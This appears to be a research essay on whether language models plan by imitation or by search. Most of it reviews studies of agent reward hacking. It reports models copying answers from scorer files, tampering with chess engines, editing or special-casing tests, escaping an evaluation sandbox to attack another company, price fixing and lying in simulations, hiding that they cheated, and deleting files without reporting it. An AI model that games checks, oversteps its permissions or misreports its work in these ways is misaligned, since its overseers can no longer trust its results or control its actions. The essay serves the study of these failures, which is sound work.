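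Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something closer to a comparison of options in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its internal activity represented both "rabbit" and "habit". It ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word's representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

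Candidate endings were therefore active in the model and influenced the words leading up to them. But the plan covered only one line, and any human poet might have made it. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so doing the same helps a network predict poetry well. Imitating people who plan can require planning, which makes the contrast between imitation and search less sharp than Byrnes suggests.

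Training a model as an assistant can also make its predictions reflect its preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a simple probability problem for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially more probability to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

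The odds of a fair coin don't depend on the task, so the assistant's prediction was worse than the base model's. In this experiment, training on good behaviour also changed the predictions, whereas the general argument treats the world model and the objective as separate parts. If the same happens when a model plans, it might underestimate how well a harmful plan would work. That error could keep the plan from ranking first, but it is a poor safeguard if further training makes the predictions more accurate.

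### What reward training adds

Another way to compare the two views is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves every problem its reward-trained version can solve, training has probably made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose the base model solves each of a test's two problems in 1% of attempts, while the trained model usually solves one and never solves the other.

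| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Reward-trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test problems given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Training on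 a stronger model's worked solutions, known as *distillation*, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

A model may guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model answered 25 problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The trained model also answered 25, with sound reasoning for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's success on this set.

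Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a reason why reward training struggles to add solutions. A common method compares each attempt i with the others at the same problem, using

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its value is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the success. If all eight fail, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward. The problems it most needs to learn from therefore teach it nothing.

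Cai and colleagues got around this with a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or not solve at all. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued training with rewards. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

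The paper's title credits reinforcement learning with the gain, but the new ideas came partly from the teacher. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. It also fits the general argument, because a little new knowledge gave the models more solutions to find, and rewards then made those solutions more reliable.

Other studies find that rewards alone can add abilities. Some count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are sound, and find that training improves results on that measure. Others train for much longer. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports tasks that the trained model solved but the base model failed however many attempts it had. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other kinds of further training. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text, but small models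 seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Rewards can matter a great deal for safety even if they only make existing solutions more likely. Suppose a base model proposes recalibrating the water plant's sensor in one attempt out of a thousand. If each round of training collects 100 attempts, the plan appears in about 10% of rounds. When it does, it earns the best possible score, and training makes it more likely. After enough rounds the model may propose it nearly every time, but a pass@k test would show no new ability because the base model could already write the plan.

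Long tasks also limit what pass@k can show. If a plan has 20 steps and the base model has a 50% chance of taking each one, it produces the whole plan about once in a million attempts. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss the plan, even though every step is ordinary. Training that rewards partial progress could still reach it. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that their experiments did not find.

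Current models tend to give familiar answers to open questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. This repetition fits the sampling view, though a search that always found the same best answer would also produce it. The conventional content of the answers is stronger evidence for sampling, because there is no correct metaphor for a search to find.

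### New mathematics

Language models have recently proved results that no person had proved. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and in August 2026 Anthropic described how a research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Beyond that, Sumner mostly sent encouragement.

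The process was clearly a search, since the copies generated many candidates, tested them and kept those that passed. But it drew on human work. Claude combined two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000, and Anthropic describes the important step as treating together some mathematical objects that others had handled separately. The result, as in the example of the 20-step plan, was a new combination of familiar parts.

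Two months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026), Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't.

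The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November looks much less like human work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have written. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

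A proof's length alone doesn't make its ideas strange, because formal proofs spell out routine steps and automatic tools can make them longer than necessary. A person also chose the direction of the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting and guided the search to one where two ideas might work together. The five-page counterexample is in one way more surprising, because mathematicians could easily have written something that short but had failed for decades to find it.

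These results rule out the crude sampling view that a model can only repeat plans people have already written. They are compatible with a more careful version, in which a model that predicts mathematicians well enough should also predict how they would prove something new, just as a model that has learned a character can write that character in a new situation. But a proof that mathematicians had missed for decades is hardly a typical continuation of their work, so thousands of attempts with reliable checks explain it better than imitation alone.

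In February 2026, Byrnes predicted that models that rely on imitation would stay close to human knowledge. The proofs are evidence against a strong version of that prediction. They don't test the sealed box, because people chose the problems and supplied the literature, and an exact test of success already existed.

### Research without a reliable test

Models have done much worse at research where good work is harder to recognize. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a better method for training AI. People had recently invented one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results.

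Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better, though neither fully solved the task. Because they knew about the method, they could consider it as a plan. But the newer models may also have been more capable in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and often relied on their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

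A model that relies on its first attempt isn't searching. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis did no harm because Claude could identify them as failures. When a model can't distinguish a good research result from a mediocre one, extra attempts bring little benefit, and it may keep whichever result looks most like good research. A bias toward its own output makes this worse.

Training a new AI model does give a measurable score, so the lack of a test can't fully explain the October result. But each experiment takes time and money, while a computer can check a step in a proof almost immediately. The models may also have lacked ideas worth testing. Epoch AI's two studies don't distinguish between these explanations.

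### When each view holds

The sampling view fits best when a model answers once and nothing scores the answer. If an engineer asks an assistant how to reduce the water plant's alarms, the assistant will probably suggest maintenance that other engineers recommend. More knowledge of pumps and sensors makes this advice more accurate. The assistant may also know how to silence the sensor but be unlikely to suggest it.

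Now suppose the engineer has 60 copies of the assistant propose plans, tests each plan in an accurate simulator, and keeps the one with the fewest alarms. The proposals are still human-like, but the engineer now chooses among them by alarm count. If even one copy proposes recalibrating the sensor, the engineer will keep that plan. Knowledge now has the effect that the general argument predicts, because each additional workable plan is another chance for the engineer to choose wrongly by relying on a bad score.

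The winning plan may be one that people already know. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, both of which human businesses have done. Search can find a harmful plan early because people have described it so often, and it would need to find new plans only after exhausting familiar ones.

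Marks and colleagues expect later training to teach models more new things as companies do more of it, which would weaken one reason for the sampling view. Such training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not find that their account of assistants as human-like characters became less useful. They are unsure whether the account will remain as useful, especially if companies train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

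A single quick answer can also come from an earlier search. AlphaZero's network learned to immediately propose moves that had previously taken hundreds of simulations to find, and reward training can do the same for a language model. If the water plant's assistant immediately suggests recalibrating the sensor, the engineer can't tell from the answer whether it is repeating advice from a maintenance manual or a trick that earned high scores in training.

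## Language-model agents that reach goals by unintended technical routes

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to run next. Repairing software requires knowledge of how files and folders work, what a test is, which program runs the tests and where that program records the result. Developers want models to have this knowledge because ordinary programming depends on it. But the same knowledge also lets an agent predict that it will pass if it edits the test or copies an answer that someone left on the disk.

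*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight commands. o3 listed the contents of the task's folder and found a file that the instructions didn't mention, which belonged to the scoring system and contained the answers. It copied them and finished in two commands.

o3 predicted correctly that the file would hold what it needed, so this was reward hacking and not model exploitation. Where models showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the runs that used a shortcut, and the agents often described it as a sensible way to save effort.

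### A chess engine that no model could beat

Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real chess game includes switching the pieces while the opponent looks away. In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a similar opportunity on a computer. They told each model to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for it, and gave the model access to the files that ran the game. The model could win only by tampering, for example by changing the recorded position or replacing the engine. According to *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which repeated the experiment, Palisade found such behaviour in 88% of runs with o3, 36% with the earlier OpenAI model o1-preview, and none with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

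One objection is that the experiment invited tampering. The instructions set a goal that the model could not reach honestly and encouraged it to "take a look around". A person might reasonably treat that as a puzzle about the computer rather than a game of chess. The repeat experiment tested this objection by adding one sentence to the original instructions. Another language model read each run and judged whether the agent had attempted a hack or had only planned or hinted at one.

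| Added sentence | o3: attempted | o3: planned or hinted | o1-preview: attempted | o1-preview: planned or hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at all costs | 76% | 22% | 41% | 39% |
| None | 72% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The objection is largely right about how often models tamper. A three-word request reduced o3's rate by five sixths, so the original figure is a poor guide to what o3 does when people make their wishes clear. Still, o3 sometimes acted against a plain request, and its attempts after "don't cheat" succeeded more often than those after the narrower prohibitions. The objection also doesn't explain how o3 knew which file to change, since no prompt identified the file.

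Claude Opus 4 never attempted a hack under any of these prompts. When instructed to win at all costs, however, it planned or hinted at a hack in 27% of runs. It sometimes noticed a vulnerability in the game but did not exploit it, so an agent can find a harmful plan without carrying it out.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that Palisade's study measured the intended behaviour reasonably well. It expresses less confidence about how much of that behaviour a single chess task covers and how far the result applies elsewhere.

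### Programming tests that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) extends the idea of an unwinnable task to programming. For example, an agent might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers when one of the tests passes only if the function rejects 7. The researchers instruct the agent to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts it, so an agent that passes every test has broken its instructions. They can then use the pass rate as the cheating rate without judging what the agent intended.

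A language model wrote the contradictory tests. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the code with the original correct repair and on the unrepaired code. They discarded the 3% to 9% of tests that either version passed.

When each task contained one wrong expected answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. A large project contains more files that an agent can interfere with, but the agents also had more tools for the repairs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

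Some agents cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test, gave different answers on successive calls, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything. Writing such programs takes more specific knowledge of how the programming language works than editing the tests does. GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

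Because the methods vary, blocking one of them is only a partial defence. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from using other methods, so it worked best against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing. The ban on recalibrating the water plant's sensor also blocked one method and left others available. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

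Instructions had a large effect here too. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if a test was wrong. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the software repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests even under the strict prompt.

That figure fell to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let the agent hand the task to a person and end the run. o3's rate fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models still knew how to cheat but did so far less once they had an acceptable alternative, so much of their cheating seems to have depended on having no other way to finish.

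### When an honest solution exists

Tasks that can't be completed honestly are unusual, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found cheating on tasks that people can solve. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of difficult AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of these tasks, the model cheated in every run.

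METR suggests that the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. It could therefore see how to get round the scoring, and access to the program may also have drawn its attention to the possibility. METR adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software connecting the model to the computer was different.

The estimates come from two methods. RE-Bench scores have no upper limit, so METR's staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores, then every run on the tasks where they had found cheating. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a cheat looks the same as an honest success. METR therefore had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to check. On a set of runs by an older model, the methods agreed on two cases, but each missed cases the other found. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher.

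Asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on the RE-Bench task where METR tried it, unlike in the chess experiment. o3 also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences. The paid human testers, who earned more for higher scores, almost never used such tricks, although they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

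o3's greater knowledge of human intentions let it recognise the cheat, but was not enough to stop it from cheating. After o3 had produced one plan to steal the correct answer from the scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR contrasts this with an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of what people wanted from the game.

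Some attempts rested on false beliefs. In many runs of a programming-contest task, the agent wrongly assumed that the answers were stored on the computer and wrote code to read them. METR counts this as reward hacking because training probably instilled the habit, but the plan itself is model exploitation. An agent with better knowledge would drop it and might find a shortcut that works.

### What a warning can prevent

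Developers can forbid shortcuts they know about, but the most worrying shortcuts are the ones nobody has noticed. To compare the two cases, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder with the solution and the tests in each of 89 programming tasks and varied how much the prompt disclosed. Software recorded every time an agent opened the files in this folder, and the table gives the share of runs in which this happened.

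| Model | No warning | Avoid any unintended shortcut | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

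For four of the five models, a general warning removed about half of the cheating and a specific one removed nearly all of it. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the realistic case, because a developer can't describe a loophole that no one has found. A model may also interpret even an exact prohibition narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files did not forbid running them.

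The rates without a warning probably overstate bad intent, because the notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But the software recorded only the planted shortcuts, so it counted an agent that found a different one as honest.

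Warning an agent not to cheat can also divert it to another route. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. Without a warning, they cheated in 33% of runs, often by searching the internet for published solutions. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the overall rate to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

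### Reports from developers and evaluators in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes similar behaviour in a model that sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user asked for. Anthropic's analysis of the network's internal activity indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. In one example, the model tried to avoid a second review of its code.

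The card also reports that the model often reasons about how its work will be graded, sometimes without writing this down. This awareness increased during training and was lower in normal use. Training by reward could produce this pattern, because a model that predicts what the grader will accept can get more reward, whether or not it does the work properly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator, has found that every model it tested tried to cheat in exercises where models must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. Useful and harmful knowledge are unusually close here, because the skills a model needs to find weaknesses in the target also apply to the software that runs the test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a run counts as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted target or breaks a rule.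 A language model reviewed each run, and AISI refined it against examples that people had identified. The reviewing model may still miss cases, so the results are minimum estimates.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. In the most serious attempt, a model working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

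*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages to find ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Their objective was still only a test score, but their options included attacking another company's computers.

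Asking agents afterwards does not reliably reveal whether they cheated. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

### Whether more knowledgeable models cheat more

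Zhong and colleagues found that, among eight models released by 2025, the more capable ones generally cheated more on software repairs, as might be expected if knowledge of computers gives agents more ways to cheat. But the newer Claude models cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

AISI, however, found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. In its tests, Mythos Preview cheated slightly less than Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance, yet Anthropic's results imply that Mythos Preview is much better at exploiting software flaws than even the later Opus 4.8. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%) but cheated at rates of 0% and 11.8%.

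The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan made public in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, defeating the purpose of a goal and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

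OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but imprecision doesn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

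GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly has at least as much knowledge of files and programs as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its low cheating rate is therefore strong evidence against the idea that more knowledge automatically leads to more cheating. The result is compatible with the general argument, in which the objective determines which of the available plans is chosen. A developer can reduce cheating by training a model to reject shortcuts, even while the number of shortcuts the model could find keeps growing.

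Task difficulty complicates these comparisons. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and cheating rose for all 13 models. o3's rate went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and even Opus 4.5's went from 0% to 1.2%, though an increase that small in a single model could be chance. More capable models find more tasks easy, so they may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks simply because they need to less often. That advantage would shrink on harder tasks.

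A single ranking of models by honesty may not exist. Roth and colleagues ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least often of the four on ImpossibleBench but most often with the planted files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested agents in 21 games, likewise found that cheating in one setting did not predict cheating in another. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may therefore not hold on tasks unlike Gray Swan's.

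### Separating ability from readiness

An agent cheats only if it finds a shortcut and then uses it. The cheating rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(cheats) = P(finds a shortcut) × P(uses it, having found it).

Suppose one model finds a shortcut on 20% of tasks and uses half of those it finds, so it cheats on 10% of tasks. Its successor finds a shortcut on 80% of tasks but uses only 5% of them, so it cheats on 4%. A public ranking would show an improvement, even though the successor finds shortcuts on four times as many tasks. If a change in training led it to use half of them, as the old model did, it would cheat on 40% of tasks.

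One way to measure models' ability to find shortcuts is to ask for them directly. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models were told to find ways to pass 1,860 programming tasks without solving them, and they succeeded on 409 (22%). The models could not read the checking program. Another language model removed the runs that had solved the task honestly, and people found no mistakes in the first 49 tasks they checked. Because these agents were following instructions, their success doesn't show whether they would have cheated unasked. Asking also gives only a minimum estimate of ability, since a model may refuse, hold back or fail to think of a shortcut it would have discovered while working.

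Researchers who tested only Fable 5, the public product, would badly underestimate the underlying model's knowledge of cybersecurity. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but when Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, an earlier model answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as that earlier model on cybersecurity tests.

A model can also learn about its grader before it uses that knowledge. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model on tests that contained three deliberate loopholes. At intervals, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Other language models scored the answers. The model got better at answering all three questions before it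 began to cheat regularly. By the end of training, about 65% of its solutions were cheats.

In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched to rewarding correct solutions. The model largely stopped cheating but still knew about the loopholes. It could explain them when asked, and it quickly went back to cheating once they rewarded cheating again. The experiment used a fairly small model and planted loopholes, so larger models may learn differently.

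Comparing pairs of models with a shared origin partly separates the two factors. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Because both models had learned the same things from text, the difference must come from later training. That training could have made R1-Zero more willing to cheat, better at finding shortcuts, or both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive and declines to infer a general effect of model size from differences in cheating rates.

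Experiments can also give every agent the same shortcut. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents saw a shared record of their teammates' work. When it included a cheat that had passed, 94% of them cheated, although they rarely did so alone. Seeing the cheat taught them the method and suggested that it was acceptable. Vaid separated these effects by changing only whether the cheat was marked as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied it when it was marked as accepted, and most still did when it was marked as rejected. Knowing the method was therefore enough for many agents, and approval persuaded most of the rest.

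Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An example from one problem may not have revealed the shortcut in the next, so the experience probably made agents more ready to look for one. This complicates the formula above, because an agent that is willing to cheat searches for shortcuts, so its readiness also affects how many it finds.

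A fuller test would use tasks that have both an honest solution and a planted shortcut, and would divide each model's runs into three groups:

1. The agent gets the ordinary instructions, which gives the usual cheating rate.
2. The researchers ask the agent to find and report shortcuts without using them, which measures ability.
3. The researchers tell the agent about the shortcut in neutral words that neither permit nor forbid it, which measures readiness when every model has the same information.

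If two models cheat at different rates in the first group but at the same rate in the third, they probably differ in what they find. Any gap that remains in the third group reflects a difference in readiness to cheat. Roth and colleagues' prompts come close to this design, but each one that disclosed more about the shortcut also prohibited it more precisely, so we can't separate the effects of information and prohibition. Researchers would have to make the tasks equally hard for each model, or a stronger model might ignore the shortcut because the honest solution was quick.

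Testers would also have to hide from the agent that it is being tested. An agent that recognises a planted file as bait may leave it alone for that reason, and would then look less willing to cheat than it is. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often realises when it is being evaluated and does not always say so.

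## Experiments that change what an agent can perceive or know

Comparing the cheating rates of two fully trained language models can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the models also differ in their training and tendency to cheat. A better test keeps the objective fixed and changes what the agent can perceive or know. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early attempt at this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), training agents on flawed rewards in four simulations and measuring the true reward separately.

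| Simulation | What the agent controls | Example of a flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | The acceleration of some of the cars | Average speed instead of average journey time |
| Epidemic | The strictness of social-distancing rules | Health and the economy, but not political cost |
| Diabetes | A patient's insulin doses | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane flying over a river | Too little weight on smooth movement |

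Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, or proxies. In the main experiment, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

In the clearest case, an agent drives a car joining a motorway from a slip road. It sees the position and speed of its own car and of the cars just ahead and behind. The designers want short journeys, but they reward the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

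Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and an eleventh is about to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 60 km/h and take one minute per kilometre. If it stops, the other ten speed up to 75 km/h, and the average speed rises to 68 km/h even though one car is standing still. If that car waits ten minutes and then drives the kilometre at 75 km/h, the average time to cover the kilometre, including the wait, rises from 1 minute to about 1.7.

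Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a *phase transition*. One would expect it in any agent that picks the option with the highest score. The agent's estimate of the bad plan can improve gradually, but its behaviour switches all at once when that estimate exceeds its estimate of the good plan. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning.

Some of the five cases are less worrying than others. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when few of them are visibly ill. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing one visit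 saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, though many patients would still prefer it.

Another proxy rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, so they scored higher on both the proxy and the game itself. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

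Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so the proxies weren't obviously bad. Only the average-speed proxy on the slip road had a negative correlation.

### Better knowledge or more optimization

Pan and colleagues treat network size as one form of "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They also varied three other factors, some more closely related to the agent's knowledge than others.

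One experiment in a traffic simulation rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Finer steps give the agent more actions to choose from but no new information about the world.

In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but then the true reward fell. Longer training gives an agent more experience to learn from, but it also pushes the policy harder towards the proxy, so this result doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of optimization. Changing network size has the same problem, because a larger network can both store finer predictions and carry out more complicated policies. These agents learned by trial and error without a separate world model, so there was no way to improve their knowledge separately from their optimization.

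The epidemic experiment varied the share of the population tested at random each day. The agent sees only the test results, so more testing gives it a better picture of the outbreak without changing its network, actions or reward. This was the cleanest of the four tests and had the weakest result. The true reward fell slightly as testing increased, but the proxy reward showed no clear change. If better information had revealed a more rewarding plan, the proxy reward should have risen. More testing also improves only the agent's view of the present, not its ability to predict what a rule will do.

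The 2022 experiments are therefore good evidence that more capable agents can produce worse outcomes when given a bad objective, and they fit the theorem that limiting optimization can help. They are only weak evidence about the effect of knowledge in particular.

### Later experiments with language models

Larger language models don't always exploit a flawed score more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained against the same learned scorer. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but the gap between its learned score and its true score was almost the same as the smaller model's.

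*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. Nearly all models passed the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests of the same software, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller, though it never disappeared. Part of this trend may simply reflect skill, because a weak model can fail hidden tests by programming poorly, without having exploited anything.

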